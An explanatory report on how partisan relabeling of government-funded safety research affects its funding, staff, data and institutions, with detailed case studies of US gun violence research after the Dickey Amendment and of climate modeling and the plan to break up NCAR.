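# How partisan relabeling of technical safety research has affected its continuity

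## What partisan relabeling is and how continuity can be measured

Governments fund technical work meant to prevent harm, such as counting injuries and infections, modeling the climate, and testing voting machines or AI systems. This work takes years to produce benefits and often outlasts the government that started it. Partisan relabeling occurs when the public or its representatives come to regard a line of research as belonging to one political party and publicly describe it that way. Opponents, supporters, or the officials in charge can cause this, even if the research itself has not changed.

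Continuity is how far a field's funding, staff, data series, methods and institutions carry on through a political change. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where two parties take turns controlling the federal government, which funds more research than any other body in the world.

### Relabeling and the things people confuse it with

The Cultural Cognition Project (2013), the research group of Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan, described how a factual question can become a badge of "membership in and loyalty to opposing groups". People then have a stake in agreeing with their own side, and they read the evidence accordingly. Kahan's main example was the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. His paper *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* recounts how political dispute blocked laws in every state but one that would have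 required the vaccine for girls. In experiments, people split further over the vaccine's risks when they saw cues that groups were in conflict over it, and a fictional advocate's appearance alone could be such a cue.

Like the HPV vaccine, the hepatitis B vaccine protects against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer. Health authorities added it to the states' vaccination schedules administratively, and parents first heard of it from their pediatricians. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, this route kept it from becoming a partisan issue like the HPV vaccine. So whether a subject acquires a party label depends on who introduces it and how, not just on how sensitive it is.

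Relabeling is narrower than what scholars call the politicization of science. In *Competition over the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman use that term for exploiting the uncertainty inherent in science to promote an agenda, which is an attack on findings. A politician can relabel a field without disputing any of its results, by treating the people in it as if they worked for the other side.

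Renaming is a formal change to the name of an agency, program or field. For example, the US government's AI testing center has changed its name twice. Renaming may come with relabeling or be an attempt to escape it, and the work may or may not change, so the name is poor evidence of whether the work has continued.

Programs can lose funding without partisan relabeling. A legislature may trim every program by 5% because it is short of money, or end one that has finished its work. The signs of partisan relabeling are a cut to one topic while related topics keep their funding, and a public justification that refers to whose cause the topic serves.

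Justified criticism is the hardest thing to separate from relabeling, because some research really is advocacy. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Science Can't Settle Political Disputes* describes institutes that business lobbies and allied scientists set up to question inconvenient results, apparently to delay regulation. It was accurate to call those institutes partisan. A workable test is whether the critic names a fault, such as a biased sample or a hidden sponsor, that would still be a fault if the results favored the critic's own party. The remedy a critic proposes is also evidence, because critics of method want the study done better, while critics of allegiance want the topic dropped. A speech can contain both complaints, in which case both deserve an answer.

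### How American research is exposed to politics

Congress decides most research budgets one year at a time. Agencies send their requests to the president, who sends a budget request to Congress. The House and Senate appropriations committees each draft spending bills, account by account. The two chambers then settle their differences, and the president signs or vetoes the result. A separate law, called an authorizing statute, creates an agency or program and defines its duties but does not itself supply the money. US particle physicists complained in *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6* (2022) that appropriations often fail to match the sums these statutes authorize. They also noted that Congress can shrink a long project in any year, whereas European systems can guarantee several years of funding at once.

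When Congress hasn't passed its spending bills by October 1, the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running. Without one, agencies without funding must stop work. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 laws since fiscal 1977 that extended stopgap funding for the full fiscal year for at least part of the budget. The stopgap in force in early December 2026 expires on December 11.

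Congress can also limit how an agency uses its money by attaching a condition, called an appropriations rider, to a spending law. The rider best known to researchers is the Dickey Amendment on gun violence. Riders can protect research too. Physics Today's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* describes one in the 2026 spending law that stops the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) from changing the rates at which they reimburse overhead costs, such as equipment and buildings. Two of those agencies had tried to cap the rates the year before.

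Report language, the committees' written explanation of a spending bill, is weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Report Language* (2015) explains that it does not bind agencies as a statute does, though they usually try to comply. However, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an advocacy group's analysis from November 2026, the Senate complains in its latest report language that the administration did not respect earlier limits on cuts to NSF's divisions.

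A president can issue an executive order, a directive to federal agencies, without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. In 2020 President Trump used one to create a category of career jobs with weaker protection against dismissal. President Biden revoked the order in 2021, and Trump restored it in January 2025. The final rule followed in February 2026 and affects an estimated 50,000 employees, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). The category is for "policy-influencing" posts. The administration interprets that term to include people who merely work with unpublished policy proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), and a government scientist who comments on draft regulations might well do that.

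Agencies can also cancel grants, which fund most federally supported university research. Government Executive (2026) reported that Congress largely rejected the president's proposed science cuts for fiscal 2026, but the administration reduced science spending anyway by canceling grants at NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a draft rule under which political appointees would check whether every competitive grant advanced the president's priorities before it was awarded. The draft drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Congress then barred the administration from finalizing the rule until December 11. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently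 to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that Congress should make the bar permanent.

Presidents appoint the heads of most agencies, some with the Senate's consent. Career staff have job protections that depend partly on how long they have held their posts. New employees and newly promoted supervisors serve a probationary period, generally of one or two years, so a scientist with twenty years' service can become easier to dismiss after taking charge of a team. *Federal Workforce* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how the rules changed. Before 2025, an agency deciding whether to keep a probationary employee had to consider whether the person's performance or conduct was unsatisfactory. Since April 2025, it may also consider whether keeping the person would advance organizational goals, and the employee must show that staying is in the public interest. As of June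 2026, the government's position was that dismissed probationary employees had no right of appeal until a new rule was final.

### Five measures of continuity

Funding is the easiest measure to count but also the easiest to misread, because a budget has at least three values: what the president requested, what Congress appropriated and what the agency spent. For fiscal 2026, the president requested a 57% cut to NSF and Congress made a 3.4% cut, according to *The Republicans Made Peace With Science* (Furnas and Wang, 2026). A headline about the request therefore describes a cut that may not happen. The agency may also spend less than Congress appropriated if it spends slowly or cancels awards.

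Continuity of staff can be measured by headcount, but also by who left and why. beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs* reports that the journal *Science* counted 10,109 departures in 2025 among federal employees with doctorates in science, technology or health fields, 14% of all such staff. Net losses can be much smaller than departures. In GAO's data, the National Park Service recorded 7,625 separations in 2025, but its workforce shrank by only 2,940 because it also hired. Departure counts also don't show why people left. Nearly four-fifths of those who left the agencies GAO examined did so voluntarily, but that category includes retirements and people who took the administration's offer of deferred resignation.

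Publications show whether the work still reaches anyone, but they lag behind the research. A paper published this year may use data from three years ago, so a steady count just after a political attack proves little. Counts by topic are more informative than totals because researchers can keep publishing at the same rate while avoiding the disputed subject. Avoiding permitted work out of fear is called a chilling effect.

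A data series, the record of one quantity over many years, has continuity if it continues on schedule, by the same method and in public. Damage to this kind of continuity is the hardest to repair, because a later government can hire new staff but cannot go back and survey a winter that was missed.

The last measure covers institutions, including the agency's legal mandate, governing boards, advisory committees and standing with the people it serves. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) argues from twenty years of records that NSF's standing in the executive branch collapsed while the appropriations committees kept defending the agency. The National Science Board, which governs NSF, is a smaller example of the same split. In its draft for 2027, the Senate keeps the board's funding flat at $5 million and expresses alarm that the entire board has been dismissed,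 according to Stand Up for Science Foundation.

One measure of continuity is not enough. Suppose a federal office with 50 employees studies why dams fail, and a party leader begins to call it an arm of the other party. A headcount would show whether the office then lost its staff, but it would miss the change if the office kept them and a political appointee had to approve everything they published.

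| | Before | Office loses staff | Office loses the right to publish freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Employees | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Papers, first year after | 30 | 27 | 6 |
| Papers, third year after | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Yearly census of dam defects | 50 states | 31 states | 50 states, unreleased |
| Legal mandate | intact | intact | intact |

The budget and the mandate alone would not show the damage. In the version with fewer staff, the paper count also stays normal for a year because the remaining employees are finishing old projects. A new administration could release the withheld census in an afternoon, but it could not recover the data for the 19 missing states.

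In 2025, two real agencies came close to the version with fewer staff. The final 2026 budget gave NIH 0.9% more than the year before and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) 0.2% less, according to Harvard University's *Congress Moves to Finalize FY26 Appropriations* (2026). But between December 2024 and December 2025, NIH went from 21,445 employees to 17,070, a loss of 20%, and the CDC went from 12,788 to 9,769, a loss of 24%, according to GAO's headcounts. The budget and calendar years do not line up exactly, but the difference in dates is far too small to explain the gap between funding and staffing.

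### Confounding and selection

Those losses are not necessarily the result of a party label. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the whole federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10% after January 2025, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lost 17% and NASA 12%. If the general decline is the right baseline, only about 7 of NIST's 17 percentage points and 2 of NASA's 12 need a separate explanation. Even that excess may have ordinary causes. An agency with many staff near retirement, or with skills that private firms want, will lose more people to the same resignation offer. Departures of probationary employees may also explain some of the excess. At the Department of Energy, 34% of them left in 2025, compared with 19% of all employees, but at the Interior Department the figures were 22% and 31%.

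Something else that happened at the same time may have caused the fall, a problem known as confounding. Timing is only weak evidence that the label was responsible, because politicians tend to notice a field when it has just grown quickly, and a field at an unusual peak would probably decline somewhat anyway. Better evidence comes from comparing the program with a closely related one that was not relabeled, from documents in which officials explain their decisions, and from cuts so specific that no general cause could have produced them, such as a rider that names a single topic.

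Selection bias is a separate problem, and measuring the famous cases more carefully won't fix it, because they are famous for having gone badly. Suppose politicians attack 100 programs, of which 90 continue and 10 collapse. A historian who studies only the 10 collapses will find that every attack succeeded, when the true rate was one in ten. Failed attacks are less well remembered. Between 2009 and 2012, prominent House Republicans tried three times to abolish or deeply cut NSF's funding for political science, and few people outside that discipline could name the episode. The famous cases can also understate the damage, since a small program can close without a news story and a study that nobody dared to propose leaves no record. They can show how damage happens, but estimating how often it happens requires evidence on programs that survived and on research as a whole.

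### Federal science funding under each party

Furnas, Fishman and colleagues (2025) provide the best overall evidence in *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States*. They examined how appropriations for 171 science and research accounts at 27 agencies varied from 1980 to 2020 with the party in control of the House, the Senate and the presidency, given the size of the total budget. Accounts received on average about $150 million more when Republicans held the House and about $100 million more under a Republican president, contrary to the usual assumption. Control of the Senate made no clear difference, perhaps because most bills there need votes from both parties.

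The pattern varied by agency. NIH did better under both Republican Houses and Republican presidents. The Commerce Department's science accounts did worse under Republican presidents. The Department of Energy's appeared to do worse under Republican Houses, though that difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

When the researchers added controls for the deficit, unemployment and other conditions, the differences kept their direction and rough size but were no longer statistically significant. Although there are thousands of account-years, party control changes only with elections, so the comparison rests on a few political eras. Furnas and colleagues call the results descriptive and warn against reading them as cause and effect. They suggest that Democrats may have more competing priorities, or that Republicans favor science spending because much of it goes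 to private contractors. A cautious conclusion is that Republican control did not generally mean less money for science in those four decades.

They also examined $1.3 trillion in grants from 103 federal funders between 1952 and 2019, sorted into 22 broad fields. The share going to each field stayed roughly the same whichever party controlled Congress. That is reassuring about fields like chemistry or economics, but the categories are so wide that they reveal very little about a single disputed topic. A $5 million program would be about 0.01 percent of NIH's current budget, and its disappearance would not show up in the share for medical and health sciences.

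The data stop in 2020, and the presidency has since moved much further than Congress. Furnas and Wang consider the Trump administration's hostility to science real, but find that it has not so far reset the Republican Party's position on funding. The 2027 budget is a harder test of that position. The president asked for a 55% cut to NSF. McKenzie (2026) reported in November, in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, that House appropriators backed cuts of 20% to NSF and 17% to NASA's science programs, while the Republican-led Senate committee proposed modest increases for both.

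## Gun violence research after the Dickey Amendment

In the late 1990s, American gun violence research lost most of its CDC funding after gun rights groups and their allies in Congress described it as taxpayer-funded gun control. Several teams have since counted the field's grants and papers, and their counts support only part of the usual account.

### How Congress restricted the research

The CDC began treating gun violence as a public health problem in 1983, according to Good Morning America. Mark Rosenberg, who later directed the agency's injury center, recalled that car crashes and guns were the two common causes of fatal injury at the time. The idea was to study shootings much as researchers study crashes, by counting them, finding out what raises the risk and testing ways to lower it.

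Congressional Digest's *Gun Violence Research* (2015) traces the political trouble to a CDC-funded study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. Arthur Kellermann and colleagues compared homes where a homicide had happened with similar homes nearby, and found that keeping a gun at home was associated with a higher risk of homicide there. This comparison can't fully rule out the reverse explanation, that people already in danger buy guns. The National Rifle Association (NRA) accused the CDC of bias and lobbied Congress to abolish its injury center.

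Congress kept the center but restricted it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019), a House bill would have taken $2.6 million from the CDC, the amount it had reportedly spent on gun violence research the year before. The final 1996 law left the money in the CDC's budget, but the accompanying report directed the same amount to research on traumatic brain injury. Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, added the rider that bears his name. It bars the CDC from using injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Dickey said he added it because the agency's earlier recommendations on guns displayed "an emotional antigun agenda". Congress has kept renewing the rider, which would otherwise lapse each year.

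In 2011 Congress extended the restriction to the whole Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, had objected to nearly $5 million of NIH spending since 2002, and its *Three more wins in Congress for Gun Owners* (2011) lists examples. The largest was a $2.6 million study of whether teenagers treated for gunshot wounds were more likely to have been drinking or carrying a gun than teenagers hurt in other assaults. Another $2 million went to research on gun violence around bars and liquor stores, and neither project evaluated a gun law.

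A gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. The next month, President Obama directed the CDC to conduct or sponsor research on the causes and prevention of gun violence as far as the law and available funding allowed, but little funding was available. *Republicans Say No to CDC Gun Violence Research* (Beckett, 2014) reported that Obama later asked Congress for $10 million for the CDC and that Jack Kingston, a Georgia Republican, said he would oppose it. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* describes the results as three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury and nearly $2 million in 2014 from the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research agency.

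In March 2018 Congress kept the rider but added a sentence of report language noting that the health secretary had said the CDC was authorized to study the causes of gun violence. The sentence came with no money, and House appropriators then declined to provide any, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Gun violence research funding blocked*. Democrats took control of the House in 2019. PBS's *Spending deal ends two-decade freeze on gun safety research* reports that the two parties agreed that December on new money for the CDC and NIH. Each agency received $12.5 million for fiscal 2020, and the rider stayed in force.

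### Why a clause that allowed research stopped most of it at the CDC

Health officials have generally read the rider as leaving research legal. CDC staff told GAO in 2017 that they understood it to forbid advocacy, but not data collection or scientific research. They said the agency had cut back on gun research because it had lost a sum equal to its spending on that research and had learned that further cuts were possible if the research continued. This is unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect, because the agency itself cited the threat of further cuts.

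The CDC had much more at stake than its gun studies. Congressional staff cited in *Spending bill's gun research line* (Greenberg, 2018) put the agency's funding at $28 million for injury prevention and $15 million for youth violence prevention. A gun study costing a few hundred thousand dollars could have put those programs at risk. Rosenberg told Greenberg that the rider was a compromise that gave nervous lawmakers political cover to keep funding injury prevention. He also described it as a warning: "If you do research on guns, we can make your life miserable." The CDC kept funding some gun studies for a short while, but Rosenberg lost his job in 1999 and the funding plummeted.

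The vague wording added to the risk. The rider doesn't define promotion, and a study finding that a gun storage law prevents deaths is also an argument for passing one. Spending money on a purpose Congress hasn't funded can violate the Antideficiency Act, and an employee who willfully violates the act faces a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the CDC could ask GAO in advance whether a doubtful study was permissible. But a favorable ruling would not have protected the agency from an angry appropriations committee.

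In 2015 the House committee's majority wrote that the provision was meant to keep any funds "from being spent on gun research", and their report extended this to data collection that might someday support limits on access to guns. None of that was in the statute, and two years later the committee went back to the original wording. Until then, a cautious CDC official had to consider the committee's wishes as well as the law.

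Two comparisons suggest that the threat to funding mattered more than the rider's wording. After 2011 NIH worked under the same restriction as the CDC, but told GAO that it did not find the restriction so limiting and still had a broad portfolio of violence research. NIH is also much larger than the CDC, and injury is a small part of its work, so it had less to fear from a dispute over guns. The second comparison is between 2018, when Congress clarified the rider without providing money, and 2020, when it provided money without repealing the rider. Research funding rose substantially only after the 2020 change.

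Rosenberg opposed repealing the amendment in 2018 because it still gave lawmakers political cover to vote for research. At a House hearing in 2019, Andrew Morral of the research organization RAND noted the view that Congress could dedicate funding to the research and still keep the amendment, according to AAMC's *House Subcommittee Holds First Gun Injury Prevention Hearing*. Nine months later, Congress approved dedicated funding and left the amendment in place.

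### What the counts measure

The best-known statistic about the episode is that gun violence research fell by 64% between 1998 and 2012. It comes from Ted Alcorn, who counted publications from 1960 to 2014 while working for Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun control group that supported the study. Everytown's *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016) reported a fall in the number of articles, and HuffPost repeated that. But in the interview *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period* (2016), Alcorn described a fall in "the share of scientific research devoted to gun violence".

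A field's share of all papers can fall sharply even when its output holds steady. If a field publishes 90 papers a year while science as a whole grows from 1 million papers a year to 2.5 million, the field's share falls by 60%. Something like this happened to gun research. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in Alcorn's data, the number of articles rose from 1985 to 1999 and then stayed level through 2012. The end of that fast growth was a loss, but the field did not shrink by two-thirds.

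Chien and colleagues also did their own count, searching the Web of Science database for papers on American gun violence in clinical, life, and social and behavioral sciences and screening the titles by hand. Their model was log(gun papers) = α + β × year + log(all papers), so β measures growth in the field's share of the literature. They then used a statistical procedure to select the years in which β changed.

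| Period | Yearly change in share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | +17.8% | +11.1% to +24.8% |
| 1996–2002 | +3.0% | −7.6% to +14.6% |
| 2002–2011 | −8.4% | −12.8% to −3.7% |
| 2011–2018 | +20.4% | +15.1% to +26.1% |

The decline from 2002 to 2011 compounds to about 54%, roughly in line with Alcorn's figure. The rider is a plausible cause given the timing, since papers appear some time after the grants that fund them. Clinical research, which relies more on NIH, declined only briefly, and the decline was not statistically significant. This is also consistent with an effect of the rider, which did not apply to NIH until 2011.

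Federal funding can't have been the only thing driving publication. Growth in the number of papers slowed in 1996, too early for lost grants to have been the cause, although the procedure can misdate a turning point by a year or two. Gun homicides also fell steeply in the 1990s, which may have reduced interest in the subject. The recovery began around 2011, before Sandy Hook and nine years before Congress provided dedicated money.

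*Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (Stark and Shah, 2017) used death rates to predict research funding and publication counts for the 30 leading causes of death in the United States. From 2004 to 2015, gun violence research received $22 million, 1.6% of the $1.4 billion predicted. It had 1,738 publications, 4.5% of the number predicted. Gun violence killed about as many people as sepsis but received about 0.7% as much research funding.

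The rider can't account for that whole gap. Falls received even less money relative to deaths, though no rider restricted research on them. Stark and Shah acknowledge that injury research in general gets little money, but gun violence still did worse than car crashes and poisonings. Their data also begin eight years after the rider, so they don't show when the gap opened. An earlier study by Joseph Ladapo and colleagues (2013) tracked papers on firearms and young people from 1991 to 2010. According to Stark and Shah's summary, it found that publications increased by less than expected.

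CDC funding for gun violence research fell by 96% between 1996 and 2012, according to an Everytown estimate reported in Mother Jones' *The Scientist Whose Gun Research Terrified the NRA*. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers guns, puts average federal spending from 2005 to 2015 at less than $500,000 a year. Stark and Shah's figure of $22 million works out to about $1.8 million a year. The two estimates probably differ on how closely a project must concern guns to count. Many studies of suicide or alcohol, for example, touch on guns only incidentally. Either amount is very small for a national research program.

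### The recovery after 2020

A 2024 study in *JAMA Surgery* by John Lin, Megan Ranney and colleagues compared the three years before the new appropriations with the three years after. Federal funding rose from $30 million in 2017–2019 to about $150 million in 2020–2022, according to Yale Daily News' *Study shows impact of federal funding on gun violence research*. Registered clinical trials and publications increased by about 90%, and about half of the work had no funding, according to ABC 17 News' *As guns rise to leading cause of death among US children*.

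The comparison doesn't show that the money caused the whole increase, because the field was already growing quickly. If its share of the literature had kept rising by 20.4% a year, it would have grown by about 75% over three years anyway. The comparison also misses some of the money's effect, since papers from grants awarded in 2021 or 2022 would have appeared mostly after the study ended.

In a later paper, *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that from 2020 to 2022 NIH spent an average of $33.5 million a year on the subject, the CDC $16.3 million and NIJ $2.1 million. The health agencies were more likely than NIJ to fund experiments, which cost more than analyses of existing records. Researchers can do some kinds of gun study in their spare time, but they can't run a trial with hundreds of patients that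 way.

### Who stayed in the field and who paid

There is no good census of full-time gun researchers. Alcorn found only about a dozen people actively publishing on the subject in any given year, with no appreciable increase even after publications rebounded in 2013 and 2014. Some of them may also have had other specialties. HuffPost reported that young scientists who might have joined them chose other fields. People trained in a field go on to train others, so a gap in recruitment outlasts a gap in funding. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, a study of mentors and trainees in firearm research, reports that federal agencies have since funded training grants to bring in a new generation.

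The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) kept funding gun research after 1996, which preserved part of the field but changed its subject. Of the NIJ-funded papers that Lin and colleagues classified, 7% dealt with suicide, compared with 57% of those funded by health agencies. A criminal justice agency could sustain research on shootings between people, but it was poorly suited to supporting research on suicide, which accounts for more than half of American gun deaths.

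States and foundations also funded the research. California put $5 million into a firearms research center at the University of California, Davis, according to Times Higher Education's *How much research is done on gun violence in the US?*. The university already had a violence prevention program, which had studied guns in the 1990s. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* notes that the Joyce Foundation has supported gun violence research for decades, and that New Jersey and Washington State have invested considerably in it. In 2018 the philanthropy Arnold Ventures established the National Collaborative on Gun Violence Research, which has awarded more than $24 million to over 50 studies, close to the amount Congress later provided in a single year.

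Private money was a poor substitute for national data collection. The CDC used to ask about gun ownership in its large telephone survey of Americans' health, but suspended the questions about two decades ago. RAND reports that nobody has regularly collected state-level figures on gun ownership or use since then. A researcher who wants to know whether a 2010 law changed gun ownership has to rely on indirect estimates. The Tiahrt Amendments, a separate set of riders, have also kept most researchers from seeing detailed records of where guns used in crimes came from since 2003. Unlike the Dickey Amendment, these riders remain in force unless Congress repeals them.

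One data series, the National Violent Death Reporting System, did improve. It collects data on homicides and suicides, and Congress fully funded it for the first time in 2018, after researchers had asked for better data for nearly 15 years.

### The critics' case

Some of the criticism of the CDC was justified. NRA-ILA's *Defunding CDC's Nat'l Center For Injury Prevention & Control* (1999) describes a newsletter that the Trauma Foundation published with a grant from the CDC's injury center. The newsletter urged readers to tell their representatives that they supported gun laws and to "organize a picket at gun manufacturing sites". If the CDC had paid for a newsletter calling for looser gun laws, supporters of gun control would rightly have objected.

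The NRA also accused Rosenberg of running a campaign. It quoted him from a 1993 *Rolling Stone* article as envisioning a long effort to convince Americans that guns were "first and foremost, a public health menace". NRA-ILA's *Taxpayer-Funded Advocacy* (2021) adds a 1994 interview in which, it says, he wanted people to see guns as "dirty, deadly, and banned", like cigarettes. An opponent chose these short extracts, and Rosenberg maintains that lobbying was never part of the CDC's work. But when a director talks about a campaign to change public opinion, critics can more easily portray the center's studies as part of it.

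The rider was a reasonable response to the newsletter, but taking away a sum equal to the whole gun research budget was unreasonable because it penalized sound studies along with advocacy. The NRA's later conduct suggests that it objected to the subject as well as to the CDC's methods. In 1999 it argued that other federal agencies, including NIH, could take over any worthwhile research, but in 2011 it celebrated a law restricting NIH.

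Gun groups also claim that research never really stopped. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy*, an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, calls the freeze "non-existent". According to The Blaze's *Congress spending deal includes millions for the feds to research gun violence*, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade group, has listed studies that the CDC carried out despite the rider, including work on guns and suicide, lead exposure at shooting ranges, and firearm violence in Wilmington, Delaware.

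Publication counts show that gun research continued after the Dickey Amendment. Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Summary of Firearms Research Publications through September 2024* (2024) lists 276 books, chapters and articles on guns since 1990, about eight a year from one small team. Even papers crediting federal health agencies became more frequent. Lin and colleagues found 38 from 1985 to 1996 and 145 from 1997 to 2013, an increase from about three a year to nearly nine. Part of the increase may have come from researchers naming their funders more consistently, and the amendment did not apply to NIH for most of the period. Still, federally funded gun research did not stop completely in those years. After 2020, the number of papers crediting these agencies reached 63 a year.

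The critics leave out the growth that stopped after 1996. Before then, the field had been increasing its share of the literature by almost 18% a year, but it stagnated for about fifteen years while other research expanded. The CDC's share of the work also shrank far more than the total, so a list of its surviving studies gives little information about the studies it stopped funding.

The lost research might have helped gun owners too. In 1999 the NRA complained that the CDC studied the risks of guns and ignored their use in self-defense. How often people use guns in self-defense is still uncertain. In August 2026 the CDC restored to its website an estimate of 60,000 to 2.5 million defensive uses a year. *CDC Restores Study Acknowledging Self-Defense Gun Use Buried During Biden Era* (Hutchison, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Caller, reports that the agency had removed the information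 under President Biden after gun control groups lobbied it. The upper figure is about 40 times the lower one, so the estimate is of little use to either side. RAND found few rigorous studies of how gun laws affect people's ability to defend themselves.

### Cuts since 2025

In March 2025 the health department announced a reorganization that would have eliminated the injury center and moved its work into a new agency. The center lost staff in the department's layoffs the following month. The White House budget office also froze money for five of the center's programs, including firearm research, and released it only on August 20, according to *Senate and House Committees Reject Plan to Eliminate CDC Injury Center*. The center then had less than six weeks to spend the money before the fiscal year ended.

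Both appropriations committees declined to support eliminating the center, but they disagreed about firearm research. The House bill for fiscal 2026 cut its funding from $25 million to nothing, according to *House Republicans Defund Critical Gun Violence Prevention Programs* (2025), a statement from the gun control group GIFFORDS. The Senate committee kept the funding level in a bill with bipartisan support, according to GIFFORDS's *Senate Appropriators protect critical funding for gun violence prevention research* (2025). The final law followed the Senate's position and gave $12.5 million each to the CDC and NIH, the same amount they received in 2020, with no adjustment for inflation.

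The appropriation did not keep the research going as planned. RAND reports that, beginning around March 2025, NIH, the CDC and NIJ canceled millions of dollars in grants already awarded, withdrew planned calls for proposals, and canceled or postponed reviews of proposals on firearm violence. As of January 2026, none of the three had issued a new call on the subject. The grant cancellations covered many fields of research, so hostility to gun research can't explain all of them. Having several funding agencies had protected the field when Congress targeted only one, but this time NIJ stopped too, because the disruption came from the administration that controlled all of them.

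Staffing remained a problem well into 2026. Safe States Alliance's *Safe States Applauds Bipartisan Call for Secretary Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2026) reports that in September, members of both parties wrote to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. about staff shortages and barriers to hiring at the injury center. Even with its full budget, the center needs people to review proposals and manage grants.

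Universities are still investing in the subject. Virginia Commonwealth University announced a new center for gun violence research that same month, VCU News reported in *VCU launches interdisciplinary Center for Gun Violence Research*. But some of the field's major philanthropic funders cut back just as the federal agencies withdrew, so researchers can't rely on foundations to sustain their work as they did before 2020.

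## Climate modeling in the United States

Climate modelers have fewer alternatives to federal funding than gun researchers, who could sometimes continue with state or foundation grants, or by working unpaid in the evenings. Climate modeling depends on a few very large computer programs, which teams of specialists maintain for decades and run on some of the country's fastest machines. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, which develops one of those programs. A lawsuit later revealed emails in which officials had sorted the center's laboratories by whether their work fit the administration's policies.

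### What a climate model is and why it needs upkeep

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice change and affect one another. It divides the atmosphere into cells, uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate the wind, temperature and moisture in each cell a short time later, and repeats. In a common setup of NCAR's Community Earth System Model (CESM), the cells are about 100 kilometers wide and stacked in 32 layers, for a total of about 1.8 million cells. With a time step of half an hour, simulating a century takes about 1.75 million steps. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number and usually requires a time step half as long, so the simulation takes about eight times as much computation. Even then, most clouds are smaller than a cell, so modelers represent them with simplified formulas that they adjust against observations.

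Weather models solve essentially the same equations as climate models. A forecaster starts from today's measurements to predict the weather on a particular day, and small errors in those measurements ruin the forecast after about two weeks. Climate modelers instead study how the averages and extremes of many simulated years change when, for example, the amount of carbon dioxide doubles. Because the physics is shared, they can test a climate model by running it as a short weather forecast, in which a bad cloud formula often causes visible errors within days. Britain's Met Office uses one family of code for both weather and climate.

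CESM descends from a model that NCAR released to universities in 1983. It has lasted because programmers keep adapting the code to new processors and scientists keep revising the formulas as measurements improve. Every new version needs long test runs before anyone can trust its results. The code is public, so no government could easily destroy it, but the team that maintains it is easier to lose. Much of what the team knows, such as why a coefficient has a particular value, is hard to learn from the code alone.

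### Disputes in 1981 and 2006

Politicians had fought over American climate research before. In the late 1970s the Energy Department started a carbon dioxide research program. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981 and wanted to shrink the department, moved to cut the program and removed its director, David Slade. In August 1981 James Hansen, who led NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, published a forecast of global warming that reached the front page of the *New York Times*. The Energy Department then withdrew funding it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people. Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, held hearings that brought the cuts unwelcome publicity. The program continued under a new director, and in 1982 the department opened a carbon dioxide data center in Tennessee that operated until 2017.

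In 2006 NASA climate scientist James Hansen told the *New York Times* that the agency's press officials were screening his lectures, papers and interviews after he had called for prompt cuts in emissions. Within two months NASA issued new rules that let its scientists speak to reporters. NASA's inspector general concluded in 2008 that the press office had played down and misrepresented climate science in what it released to the public. Hansen stayed at NASA until he retired in 2013, and his institute kept publishing its global temperature record.

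The research institutions came through both episodes, with some loss of people in the first. Neither administration tried to close a major modeling center.

### The plan to break up NCAR

The National Science Foundation (NSF) set up the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in 1960 to provide facilities that no single university could afford. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a consortium of 129 universities and colleges, has managed it from the start. About 830 people work there, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

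Staff at the White House budget office began considering a breakup of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in November 2025. *Documents Show Real Reason Why the White House Wants to Break Up NCAR* (Martinez, 2026), an analysis for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes their draft memo of November 19. They proposed spinning off the center's supercomputer and two research aircraft, and shifting its modeling from climate to weather. They wrote that this would make it easier to align the center's mission with the administration's priorities. The budget director, Russell Vought, approved the restructuring as part of the 2027 budget.

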